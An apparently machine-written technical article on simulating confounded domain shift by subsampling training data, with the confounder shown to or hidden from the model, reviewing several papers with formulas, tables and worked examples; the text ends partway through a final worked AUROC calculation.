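# Simulating confounded domain shift by subsampling training data, with the confounder shown to the model or hidden from it

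## Domain shift, spurious correlation and why researchers create shifts themselves

Domain shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Models often lose accuracy under domain shift, and one common cause is that they rely on a pattern that held in the training data but fails elsewhere. To study this failure under controlled conditions, researchers can create the shift themselves. They selectively drop records from an existing dataset, leaving the rest unchanged, until a third variable, such as a patient's sex or hospital, predicts the right answer in the training data but either doesn't predict it or predicts the opposite in the test data.

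*Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical classifier that predicts from a Twitter user's posts whether the user smokes. By accident of data collection, 90% of the women in the training data smoke, compared with 50% of the men. The classifier therefore learns high positive weights for words that women use more than men, since those words correlate with smoking in this sample. These weights help if new users have the same smoking rates. But if only 10% of the new women smoke, and still 50% of the men, the classifier treats words typical of women as evidence of smoking even though women now smoke less than men. A rule that labelled every woman a smoker would fall from 90% accuracy on women in the training data to 10% on the new women.

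In this example, the posts are the inputs X and smoking is the label Y. Sex is the confounder Z, a variable that correlates with both X and Y and explains some or all of the correlation between them. The link between women's vocabulary and smoking is a spurious correlation, an association with the label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. A model that fits the training data well will use this association.

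Social scientists routinely control for confounders because they want to estimate causal effects. People who build text classifiers often have not done so, presumably because a confounder does little harm to prediction if its influence stays constant. Landeiro and Culotta give two reasons why it may not. Labelling costs money, so training sets tend to be small, and a small sample can show a correlation between the label Y and the confounder Z that doesn't exist in the wider population. The correlation can also change over time, as when a social media topic is associated with one political side this year and the other later.

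### Which probability changes

Three kinds of shift come up repeatedly in this literature, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask which probability moves.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes, P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes, P(X|Y) stays the same.
- Confounding shift: P(Y|Z) changes; in the cleanest case P(X|Y,Z) stays the same.

A clinic that starts to see older patients would be an example of covariate shift if a patient with given findings is as likely to be ill as before. Label shift suits cases where the label causes the inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate it with diseases that cause symptoms. An outbreak makes more people ill without changing the symptoms of the illness. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as a synonym for covariate shift,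 and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as synonyms for label shift.

In confounding shift, the label's frequency changes within the groups defined by Z. Landeiro and Culotta require only this change. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, also require P(X|Y,Z) to stay the same, and call the result conditional probability shift. In the smoker example, their condition would mean that women who smoke write the same way before and after the shift, and likewise for the other three combinations of sex and smoking.

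Landeiro and Culotta's own example concerns age and disease. In the training population, 20% of people aged 40 or under have the disease and 40% of older people do; in the target population, the figures are 10% and 50%. If the two age groups are equally large, the overall rate is 30% in both populations, so monitoring P(Y) alone would not reveal the shift, and a correction designed for label shift would have nothing to correct. The smoker example doesn't isolate the change in P(Y|Z) in this way, because with equal numbers of men and women the overall smoking rate, P(Y), also falls from 70% to 30%. In their experiments, Landeiro and Culotta therefore hold P(Y) and P(Z) fixed and vary only the link between Y and Z.

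A change in P(Z) alone is more benign. If more women join the platform but each sex smokes at its old rate, and the writing of each group stays the same, then P(Y|X,Z) does not move, as Teisseyre and Mielniczuk show. A classifier that has Z among its inputs can carry on as before. (One without Z may still need adjusting, since the same post is now more likely to come from a woman.)

Confounding shift is called provenance shift when Z is the source of a record. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. During training, one site contributes notes that its staff deliberately selected, so its prevalence, the share of positive labels, is high. When that site later sends its ordinary notes, the system may keep overestimating substance abuse there, even if the other site has not changed. The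 paper's comparison of shifts lists P(Y|X) as the quantity that label shift leaves unchanged. The standard definition instead fixes P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) then generally changes.

### Environments, scores and reference models

Much of the work on shifts assumes data from several environments. An environment, indexed e, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a region. The usual way to train on several environments is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training records and minimizes the average loss. Domain generalization aims to train a model on several environments so that it performs well on an unseen one. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) states this aim formally. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ is the loss and the average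 is over that environment's records. The ideal predictor minimizes the largest Rᵉ(f) over all possible environments. Nobody has data from every possible environment, so in practice researchers hold one out of training and report the model's performance on it.

That result is usually an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the model tends to score negative cases above positive ones, which can happen when a correlation it depends on has reversed.

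A model can have a high AUROC without any skill at the task. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. They ranked the images by hospital alone and got an AUROC of 0.861.

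To measure how much performance a model loses in a new environment, researchers compare it with an oracle, a reference model trained with data from the test environment. Zhang and colleagues use two oracles, one trained only on the test environment and one trained on all environments pooled. If ERM scores far below them, the test environment differs from the training environments in a way that affects performance. But an oracle isn't necessarily robust, because one trained only at the test hospital will learn that hospital's own spurious correlations and would still rely on them if it were used elsewhere.

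### Why a natural shift is hard to learn from

The pneumonia study also tested a real change of hospital. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sites and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. The drop could have many causes. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 63 years old, against 50 in Indiana and 47 at the NIH. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the radiologists' reports. Software labelled the others, and at Mount Sinai it marked pneumonia as present when a report listed it as a possibility. Technicians also place metal tokens in the field of view, often in a site-specific way.

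A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, so the images contained the information needed for a shortcut. Even so, Zech and colleagues concede that they cannot fully assess which factors biased the models. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* leaves the same uncertainty. Its models lost half their predictive performance on a second set of radiographs, which the paper interprets as a sign of source-specific confounding. That is plausible, but a drop in performance alone does not identify the confounder.

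Natural shifts also span more than one row of the taxonomy. According to *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), they combine changes in P(X) with changes in P(Y|X), and the two call for different remedies. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such causes for models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Their data covered 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. In one experiment they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's, so that only the annotation should have differed. Their method attributed a 7.4% change in overlap with the reference outlines to annotation, but also 1.6% to image acquisition, perhaps because annotators had worked on different subsets of cases. The standard deviation of each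 figure was larger than the figure itself. They recommend checking such attributions on synthetic data, where the true cause is known.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) shows that different shifts can cause the same drop in performance, so the drop alone cannot identify which shift occurred. In one example, a model predicts Y as φX and is evaluated by squared error. Under label shift, Y causes X, with X equal to Y plus noise, and the mean of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. Under covariate shift, X causes Y, with Y equal to X plus noise, and the mean of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. With unit variances, the expected loss changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases. Attributing the change to the right shift requires knowing the direction of causation, which generally cannot be determined from observational data.

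### What an induced shift offers, and what it gives up

The same authors had a more mundane problem with intensive-care records. They wanted to explain why a model that predicts deaths gets worse when it moves from hospitals in the American Midwest to hospitals in the South, but earlier work had found only a small drop. So they removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern training data. Their method then attributed to age 29.5% of the increase in the Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities), or 0.0108 of 0.0366. Because they had shifted age themselves, they had a known shift to check the method against, but they had no such check for the other 70% of the increase.

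The main advantage of an induced shift is that the researcher knows which variable changed. Zech and colleagues induced one to test a possible explanation for the performance drop they had found. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and was 0.641 in Indiana. The gap opened when the hospital became informative about the label, which was the only thing the researchers had changed. However, the evidence that the gap widened is stronger than the evidence that performance in Indiana fell, because the Indiana data contained only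 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap.

Researchers can also adjust the strength of an induced shift. Landeiro and Culotta vary P(Y=1|Z=1) from 0.1 to 0.9, separately in training and testing, which gives them a curve of results, whereas a pair of hospitals would give a single point. Tan and colleagues recommend drawing such a curve as a stress test before deployment. Subsampling also leaves real records unaltered and changes only which ones are present and in what proportions. In Colored MNIST, a popular test for domain generalization, researchers instead alter the data by colouring images of handwritten digits so that the colour predicts the label.

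Shifts that researchers create are less realistic than natural ones. In the 2021 hospital study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations they introduce are simple and extreme, often with a single variable that a model has to avoid to do reasonably well. Natural spurious correlations are subtler and harder to isolate. Zhang and colleagues argue that transparent tests with added confounding are still useful because they expose limits of the methods that would otherwise be hard to see. Researchers can also subsample only on variables that the dataset records, so they cannot test confounders that nobody thought to record. Most of the confounders they do test are binary, while exposures such as pollution or smoking intensity vary by degree.

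After choosing a confounder, Z, the researcher decides whether to include it in the model's inputs. In the shown condition, the model receives Z. For example, a model that predicts death in intensive care receives the patient's sex along with the vital signs and laboratory results. In the hidden condition, the researcher removes Z from the inputs and uses it only to draw the samples and score the outcome. Other inputs may still be proxies from which the model can partly infer Z, as it might infer sex from height. Zhang and colleagues intend the hidden condition to represent sampling bias from unknown factors, and the shown condition to reveal how a model behaves with direct access to the variable whose link to the label will change. The setup is otherwise identical, so comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of giving the model Z.

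## How records are dropped to create the correlation

A dataset with a binary label Y and a binary confounder Z divides into four cells. If Y is pneumonia and Z is sex, the cells are men with pneumonia, men without it, women with it and women without it. To make sex predict pneumonia, a researcher drops records from the cells at different rates. Within each cell the researcher drops records at random, so the men with pneumonia who remain still resemble all the men with pneumonia in the original dataset.

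Three numbers determine the proportions of the four cells: the share of records with Z=1, the prevalence among those records, and the prevalence among the rest. Setting all three only by dropping records sometimes means losing a lot of data, and existing procedures differ in which of the three they hold fixed.

### A target prevalence for each group

For each environment, Zhang and colleagues set a target prevalence μ for men and another for women. Their Algorithm 1 compares μ with τ, the group's original prevalence, and calculates the probability of dropping each record. It drops records only from whichever class is too large.

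Suppose a group has n records, of which nτ are positive and n(1 − τ) are negative. If τ is above μ, there are too many positives. The algorithm keeps every negative and keeps each positive with some probability k, so the expected prevalence becomes

kτ / (kτ + 1 − τ)

Setting this equal to μ and solving for k gives

k = (1 − τ)/τ × μ/(1 − μ)

and the probability of dropping a positive record is 1 − k. If τ is below μ, the algorithm instead keeps every positive and keeps each negative with probability

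k = τ/(1 − τ) × (1 − μ)/μ

In a group of 1,000 records with 100 positives, for example, a target of 0.5 gives k = 1/9, so about 100 of the 900 negatives remain, along with all 100 positives. No larger sample could reach that target, because 100 positives can make up half of at most 200 records.

MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, illustrates the effect on a full-size dataset. It has 249,995 frontal images, of which 7.37% are labelled positive for pneumonia, and 52.17% of its patients are men. The target prevalences are 0.2 for men and 0.02 for women. Zhang and colleagues don't report prevalence by sex, so we have to assume that men and women both start at 7.37%. We also have to assume that men account for the same share of frontal images as of patients.

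On those assumptions, there are about 130,400 images of men, 9,600 of them positive. Pneumonia has to become more common among men, so the algorithm keeps all the positives and about 32% of the negatives, which leaves 48,100 images. There are about 119,600 images of women, 8,800 of them positive. Pneumonia has to become rarer among women, so the algorithm keeps all the negatives and about 26% of the positives, which leaves 113,000 images. The total is about 161,000 images, of which 30% show men, compared with 30.2% in the paper.

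Zhang and colleagues apply the same procedure to four X-ray datasets and to five groups of hospitals in eICU, a database of intensive-care admissions in the United States. In eICU the label is death in hospital. These are their targets, with the original figures for each environment:

| Environment | Use | Records | Original prevalence | Original male share | Target for men | Target for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
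| eICU Midwest | Training | 10,985 | 9.43% | 54.55% | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| eICU West | Training | 4,527 | 14.42% | 55.75% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| eICU Northeast | Training | 2,495 | 13.19% | 54.07% | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| eICU, region missing | Validation | 1,846 | 12.68% | 55.58% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| eICU South | Testing | 10,827 | 11.74% | 54.12% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Training | 249,995 | 7.37% | 52.17% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
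| CheXpert (Stanford) | Training | 191,229 | 2.45% | 59.36% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Chest-Xray8 (Bethesda) | Validation | 112,120 | 1.28% | 56.49% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| PadChest (Alicante) | Testing | 99,934 | 4.90% | 49.58% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

(The paper's text once lists South among the training regions, but its tables put Northeast there and South in testing.)

In the eICU half of the table, the correlation reverses between training and test. Men die far more often than women in every training region and far less often in the test region. In the X-ray half it only disappears, because men and women in PadChest have the same target. The strength of the correlation also varies among the training environments, which Zhang and colleagues compare to sampling bias that differs in degree from site to site. A method that compares environments could detect this variation.

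### What the targets leave free

Algorithm 1 can change the number of records, the overall prevalence of the label and each group's share of the records, because it doesn't control any of them. The figures below are calculated from the published statistics and targets, again assuming equal original prevalence in men and women. The last column gives the paper's published figures.

| Environment | Records left | Prevalence after sampling | Male share, calculated | Male share, printed |
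|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU Midwest | 5,470 | 14.7% | 12.9% | 35.7% |
| eICU West | 2,420 | 22.9% | 21.4% | 57.6% |
| eICU Northeast | 1,300 | 25.2% | 22.7% | 51.2% |
| eICU, region missing | 780 | 30.0% | 55.6% | 50.3% |
| eICU South | 6,910 | 16.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 161,100 | 7.4% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| CheXpert | 91,300 | 5.1% | 30.5% | 28.6% |
| Chest-Xray8 | 27,200 | 5.3% | 42.6% | 30.8% |
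| PadChest | 97,900 | 5.0% | 49.6% | 54.6% |

Subsampling shrinks the three eICU training regions from 18,007 patients to about 9,200, and the loss is very uneven across the cells. To raise mortality among Midwestern men to 80%, the algorithm has to drop about 97% of the men who survived, which leaves around 140 of them in the largest training region. A model trained on the subsampled data could therefore do worse than one trained on the full data partly because it has seen so few surviving men. Training on a random subsample of the same size, without the added correlation, would show how much of the difference comes from the amount of data alone.

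Dropping records also changes overall prevalence. In the eICU test region it rises from 11.7% to about 17%, and in the Northeast it nearly doubles. It also doubles in CheXpert, but in MIMIC-CXR it happens to stay almost the same. Creating confounding shift this way therefore usually creates some label shift too. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, but accuracy and many scores that require a decision threshold do.

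The change in group shares is the largest of the three. By calculation, men make up 13% to 23% of the patients in the eICU training regions and 83% in the test region. A model trained mostly on women has less evidence about men, even in the shown condition, where a change in P(Z) alone would not harm a correct model.

The male shares printed for the eICU training regions do not follow from the paper's printed targets. Calculating from the targets gives about 13% for the Midwest, 21% for the West and 23% for the Northeast, but the paper prints 35.7%, 57.6% and 51.2%. The same calculation comes within half a percentage point of the printed share for the South, so it isn't obviously wrong. Different death rates for men and women don't plausibly explain the gap, because a 35.7% male share in the Midwest would require about 15.5% of the men but only 2.1% of the women to have died in the original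 data.

The calculated and printed figures also differ for Chest-Xray8, at 43% and 30.8%. The gap would make sense if pneumonia labels were about 40% rarer in images of men than in images of women. Smaller gaps, such as those for PadChest and the hospitals with no recorded region, are easier to attribute to differences between the sexes or to patients who contribute more than one image.

For the eICU training regions, the discrepancy affects the death rate as well as the number of men. With targets of 0.8 and 0.05, a Midwestern sample that is 35.7% male would have a death rate of 32%, compared with 15% for a sample that is 12.9% male. Anyone reproducing the experiment would need to know which sample the models trained on. The documentation of a later repository that uses the released software, listed by Ecosyste.ms, doesn't settle this. Its example command sets the two group targets to 0.5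 and 0.05, so users can evidently choose them freely, but that pair matches no row of the published table.

### Holding the overall proportions fixed

Landeiro and Culotta hold prevalence, P(Y), and group share, P(Z), fixed between training and testing. Their sampler takes one number, a bias b, and draws records without replacement so that P(Y=1|Z=1) = b.

One number is enough because the constraints determine the prevalence in the other group. The positives in the two groups must add up to the overall prevalence, so

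P(Y=1|Z=0) = [P(Y=1) − b × P(Z=1)] / P(Z=0)

When half the records are positive and half have Z=1, a prevalence of b in one group means a prevalence of 1 − b in the other. For example, raising the prevalence in one group to 90% lowers it to 10% in the other.

Landeiro and Culotta illustrate the sampler with 100 Twitter users, 25 in each combination of sex and city. The label is whether a user lives in New York or Los Angeles. They want 30% of the men to live in New York in the training data and 90% in the test data. For a bias of 0.3, men in New York should make up 15% of the sample, men in Los Angeles 35%, women in New York 35% and women in Los Angeles 15%. The two 35% groups run out first because each has only 25 users, so the sample can have at most 25/0.35, or about 71, users. For a bias of 0.9, the largest groups should each make up 45% of the sample, which limits it to about 55 users.

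By the same reasoning, the largest possible sample for any design is the smallest result, across cells, of dividing the number of available records by the cell's intended share of the sample. Landeiro and Culotta note that strong biases shrink the data, but they don't consider this a problem for their own experiments, which have several thousand records. They had already balanced the 6,000 users in their Twitter collection over the four cells, which leaves room to shift the correlation in either direction.

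Fixed proportions also limit how strong the correlation can be. In MIMIC-CXR, 7.37% of the images are positive and about 52% show men. If both figures stay fixed, the prevalence among men can't exceed 14.1%, which it reaches only when every positive image shows a man. The target of 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues use therefore can't be met. A researcher could meet it by choosing a higher overall prevalence and using it in both training and testing, but this would mean dropping more negatives.

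A rare confounder causes a similar difficulty. Landeiro and Culotta also predict whether film reviews are positive, with the confounder being whether the film is a horror film, as about 18% are. If that share stays fixed and half the reviews are positive, even a bias of 0.9 produces a Pearson correlation of only about 0.37 between genre and sentiment, against 0.8 in the balanced Twitter data. Most reviews are not of horror films, and their labels have to stay close to evenly split even when the horror labels are heavily skewed. Because the same bias produces a much weaker shift in the film reviews than in the Twitter data, Landeiro and Culotta plot their results against the training correlation minus the test correlation. That difference runs from −1.6 to 1.6 for the Twitter data but only from about −0.7 to 0.7 for the film reviews.

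### Describing the strength as a ratio

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification of Multi-institutional Clinical Notes*, keep the fixed proportions but describe the correlation by a ratio of prevalences:

α = P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0)

A value of 1 means the two groups have the same prevalence. Positives are more common where Z=1 if the value is above 1, and where Z=0 if it is below 1.

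Ding and colleagues use 4,405 clinical notes from two sources. Of the notes on chronic pain patients from the University of Washington (Z=0), 41.1% document drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of the notes on intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a Boston hospital database (Z=1). The difference probably reflects how researchers selected the notes at each site, not how common drug abuse was. They set the training prevalences close to these, at 0.5 and 0.2, so α is 0.4 in training, and they vary α in testing.

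Given a test value of α, the fixed proportions determine both test prevalences. Write c for the share of records with Z=1. The overall prevalence is then P(Y=1|Z=0) multiplied by (1 − c + cα), so

P(Y=1|Z=0) = P(Y=1) / (1 − c + cα)

and multiplying the result by α gives the prevalence where Z=1. If the two sources contribute equally, the overall prevalence in the training data is 35%. A test value of 2.5 exactly swaps the two sources, with 20% positive at Washington and 50% in MIMIC-III. At a test value of 10, the figures are about 6% and 64%.

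Ding and colleagues also fix the sample sizes, at 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes, and use no note twice. The amount of data therefore doesn't depend on the strength of the correlation, but many combinations become impossible. MIMIC-III has only 371 positive notes. When the sources contribute equally, training uses 200 of them, and a test set with α = 10 needs about 159 of the remaining 171. If MIMIC-III contributes 60% of the notes, training uses 240, and a test set with α = 10 would need 150, but only 131 are left.

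They tried values of c from 0.1 to 0.9 and test values of α from 0 to 10, both in steps of 0.05, which makes 3,417 combinations. They excluded the combinations that the data could not supply, which left 1,287. The testable range of α therefore varies with c, and the curves for different mixtures of sources don't all cover the same shifts.

*Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the group, keeps the same two proportions fixed, again to isolate the link between source and label. Fixing P(Y) is particularly important because the group scores models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to rise with prevalence even if the model is no better at telling positives from negatives.

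The ratio and the difference can rank the same shifts in opposite orders. Two of the training environments from the hospital study show this, with Z=1 standing for men. MIMIC-CXR has targets of 0.2 and 0.02, so α is 10 and the difference is 0.18. The western eICU region has targets of 0.7 and 0.1, so α is 7 and the difference is 0.6. The correlation is stronger in MIMIC-CXR by the ratio, but more than three times as strong in the western region by the difference. Knowing a patient's sex would change the most likely label in the western region but not in MIMIC-CXR, where the label is rare enough that most men are negative despite the higher α. Comparing strengths across datasets therefore requires the prevalences as well as α.

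The ratio α also depends on which label the researcher calls positive. Prevalences of 0.9 and 0.45 give a ratio of 2, a twofold difference, while the shares of negatives, 0.1 and 0.55, give a ratio of about 0.18, a 5.5-fold difference. When P(Y) and P(Z) are both one half, swapping the labels turns α into exactly 1/α, so the fold difference stays the same.

Tan and colleagues use that balanced case in the experiments with their DeconDTN toolkit, and they work with the logarithm of α. On this scale, zero means no correlation, and correlations of equal strength in opposite directions differ only in sign. They train at a log α of −0.6, which is a ratio of about 1 to 4 if the logarithm is to base 10. With balanced proportions, that means prevalences of roughly 20% and 80%. They test at values from −1 to 1. Landeiro and Culotta's bias is α/(1 + α) in this case, so the test range corresponds to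 biases from about 0.09 to 0.91, close to the 0.1 to 0.9 of the earlier work.

If a user doesn't specify the sizes of the training and test sets, the toolkit uses greedy subsampling to make them as large as the requested proportions allow. It also keeps all of a subject's records in the same split. Otherwise, notes on one patient could appear in both the training and test sets, and a model could score well by recognizing the patient. In a separate step during training, the toolkit gives every batch equal numbers of records from each source.

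The toolkit currently focuses on a binary label and a binary confounder. Tan and colleagues point out that subsampling becomes much harder when a confounder has many categories, some of them rare, because the rarest category that the analysis needs limits the size of the whole sample. If a confounder had 100 categories and a researcher wanted all 200 combinations of category and label to be equally common, one combination with five records would limit the sample to 1,000 records. To subsample on a continuous confounder, the researcher first has to divide it into ranges, which loses any differences within a range.

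### Altering records instead of dropping them

Researchers can also create a correlation by changing records instead of dropping them. This avoids most of the limits above, since they lose no data and can make the correlation as strong as they like. Zhang and colleagues use two such designs on the eICU data, in addition to subsampling.

One design, CorrLabel, gives the model an extra binary input, a copy of the patient's label that is flipped with a probability that depends on the region. In the strongest version, the flip probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the three training regions, 0.5 in the validation region and 0.9 in the test region. The copy is therefore always correct in one training region and wrong for 90% of the test patients. Weaker versions raise the average training probability from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5, keeping the three values 0.1 apart. At an average of 0.5, the copy is right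 about half the time in training and carries little useful information.

CorrLabel doesn't change the number of patients or the death rate, but it doesn't hold P(Z) fixed. Most patients survive, so flipping 90% of the labels produces mostly positive copies. In the South, the copy is positive for about 81% of patients. It would be positive for about 18% in a region with the Midwest's death rate and a flip probability of 0.1.

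The other design, CorrNoise, changes an input that already exists, the patient's weight at admission. To each weight the researchers add a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5. Its mean is λ for patients who died and −λ for patients who survived, and λ differs by region. They set it to 0 in validation and −1 in testing, and centre the training values on 1 or 2. When λ is 1, the two means are four standard deviations apart, so the noise by itself separates the two outcomes almost completely. The original weight blurs that separation, and it may also be informative about the outcome, so a model can't simply treat the altered input as worthless. Zhang and colleagues liken the design to a setting where sicker patients have more extreme values of some measurement in certain hospitals. (The paper is inconsistent about the spacing of λ among the training regions: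 the description of the method gives 0.1 and 0.5, and the table of results gives 0.5 and 1.0.)

Neither design suits X-rays, and Zhang and colleagues leave them out there as clinically meaningless.

Colored MNIST alters both the inputs and the labels. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the label is 0 for images of the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for images of 5 to 9. The researchers flip 25% of the labels at random, so even a model that classifies every digit correctly will match only 75% of them. They assign each image one of two colours according to its label, then flip the colour in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in testing. Colour therefore predicts the label better than digit shape does in both training environments, but a model that relies on it will be wrong on 90% of test images. Each training environment has 25,000 images, and the test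 set has 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues vary each of these settings in turn: the share of flipped labels, the average colour flip in training, and the gap between the two training environments. Doing the same by subsampling would require a dataset with enough records in every cell for every setting. The drawback of their approach is that some of the values are no longer real. After CorrNoise, for example, the admission weights are not the patients' actual weights.

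Hiding the confounder also has different effects in CorrLabel and in subsampling on sex. In CorrLabel, the flips are random, so the corrupted copy is related to a patient's other measurements only through the label. Deleting the copy from the inputs restores the original eICU data exactly, so the model can no longer learn the correlation. Subsampling on sex is harder to undo, because proxies such as height and weight remain among the inputs after the researcher removes the sex column.

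## What a model learns when it sees the confounder and when it does not

The probability that a subsampler keeps a record depends on the record's label Y and confounder Z, and on nothing else. Call this probability r(Y,Z). By Bayes' rule, the inputs X of the remaining records have the distribution

P(X | Y, Z, kept) = r(Y,Z) × P(X | Y, Z) / r(Y,Z) = P(X | Y, Z)

Subsampling therefore leaves P(X|Y,Z) unchanged, although it can change P(X), P(X|Y) and P(X|Z).

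Suppose 10% of the men in a hospital region arrive with some severe finding. Half of these men die, as do 5% of the others, so the overall death rate is 9.5%. To raise it to 80%, a researcher keeps every man who died and about 2.6% of the survivors. Sampling leaves the frequency of the finding unchanged at 53% among the men who died and 5.5% among the survivors. But most men in the sample died, so the share of all men with the finding rises from 10% to 43%. The risk of death for a given finding also changes. For men without the severe finding, it rises from 5% to 67%.

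The invariance holds within one environment. Men who die in the South may differ from men who die in the Midwest for reasons unrelated to sampling, and dropping records by label and sex doesn't remove those differences.

### The best predictor when Z is an input

Write μ_z for the prevalence in group z after sampling, and logit(p) for the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of a positive label as

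log-odds(Y=1 | x, z) = log [P(x | Y=1, z) / P(x | Y=0, z)] + logit(μ_z)

The log-ratio measures the evidence X provides about Y. It depends only on P(X|Y,Z), so subsampling does not change it. Subsampling changes only the logit(μ_z) term in the best predictor, which is a constant for each group.

If a man and a woman have equally strong evidence of a poor outcome, the best predictor still gives them different log-odds. The difference is logit(μ_M) − logit(μ_F), where M and F stand for men and women. The targets that Zhang and colleagues set for their hospital data give these offsets:

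| Environment | Use | Male–female offset | Same offset as an odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU Midwest | Training | +4.3 | 76 |
| eICU West | Training | +3.0 | 21 |
| eICU Northeast | Training | +2.1 | 8.5 |
| eICU, region missing | Validation | 0 | 1 |
| eICU South | Testing | −2.2 | 0.11 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Training | +2.5 | 12 |
| CheXpert | Training | +1.3 | 3.6 |
| Chest-Xray8 | Validation | +0.6 | 1.8 |
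| PadChest | Testing | 0 | 1 |

ERM pools the training regions. With the record counts calculated earlier, about 73% of the pooled men and 8% of the pooled women die, so the pooled offset is about +3.5 if the inputs don't reveal the region. The right offset in the South is −2.2, so the model would overstate a man's odds of dying there, relative to a woman's, by a factor of nearly 300.

The offset is the same for every man, so it doesn't change how the model ranks men against one another or women against one another. Any AUROC loss it causes comes from comparisons between a man and a woman.

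### The best predictor when Z is not an input

Without Z, the best predictor averages over its possible values:

P(Y=1 | x) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | x, z) × P(z | x)

If X identifies Z with certainty, the model learns the same predictor with or without the sex column. At the other extreme, X may carry no information about Z once Y is known. Subsampling then leaves P(X|Y) unchanged and can shift only the overall prevalence.

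Real inputs usually fall in between. To see what happens there, split X into genuine evidence g, which depends only on the label, and a proxy s, which depends only on Z. The log-odds become

log [P(g | Y=1) / P(g | Y=0)] + logit P(Y=1 | s), where P(Y=1 | s) = Σ_z μ_z × P(z | s)

The less reliably the proxy s indicates Z, the closer P(Y=1|s) is to the overall prevalence and the less s affects the prediction.

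Landeiro and Culotta derive a similar result for linear regression. Suppose y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z plus noise, and z = δ₀ + δ₁x plus noise. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that a model without z gives x a weight of β₁ + β₂δ₁ instead of the correct β₁. The error, β₂δ₁, is known as omitted variable bias. It is the strength of the link between Z and the label (β₂) times that of the link between Z and the input (δ₁), so it is zero if either link is missing.

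Zhang and colleagues say that when the prevalences of the two groups are far apart, ERM tends towards a classifier that infers Z from X and outputs the most common label for that value of Z. In the eICU training regions, such a classifier would predict death for every man and survival for every woman. If it always inferred sex correctly, it would correctly classify 10% of the men and 50% of the women in the South. With the published male share of 82.8%, its accuracy there would be about 17%.

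The description fits the X-ray data less well. Pneumonia is rare in both sexes there, at 20% or less, so the most common label is negative for both, and a classifier of this kind would ignore sex. A model's scores could still include the offset, though, and AUROC would reflect it.

### A worked example

Suppose half the records have Z=1. In training, 80% of these records are positive, compared with 20% of the records with Z=0. In the test set, the two figures swap. The model's one piece of genuine evidence is a test result G that matches the label 75% of the time regardless of Z. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, adding log 3 ≈ 1.10 to the log-odds. A negative result subtracts the same amount.

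In the shown condition, Z=1 adds log 4, or 1.39, and Z=0 subtracts it. Since 1.39 is larger than 1.10, the prediction follows Z whenever Z and G disagree. The model's accuracy is therefore the share of records in which Z matches the label, 80% in training and 20% in testing.

Computing the AUROC requires all four scores. The table gives the share of positive and negative records that receive each one.

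| Z | G | Log-odds | Positives, training | Negatives, training | Positives, testing | Negatives, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +2.48 | 60% | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | +0.29 | 20% | 15% | 5% | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.29 | 15% | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | −2.48 | 5% | 60% | 20% | 15% |

For each row, multiply the share of positives by the share of negatives with lower scores plus half the share of negatives with the same score. Then add the rows:

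Training: 0.60 × 0.975 + 0.20 × 0.875 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.88

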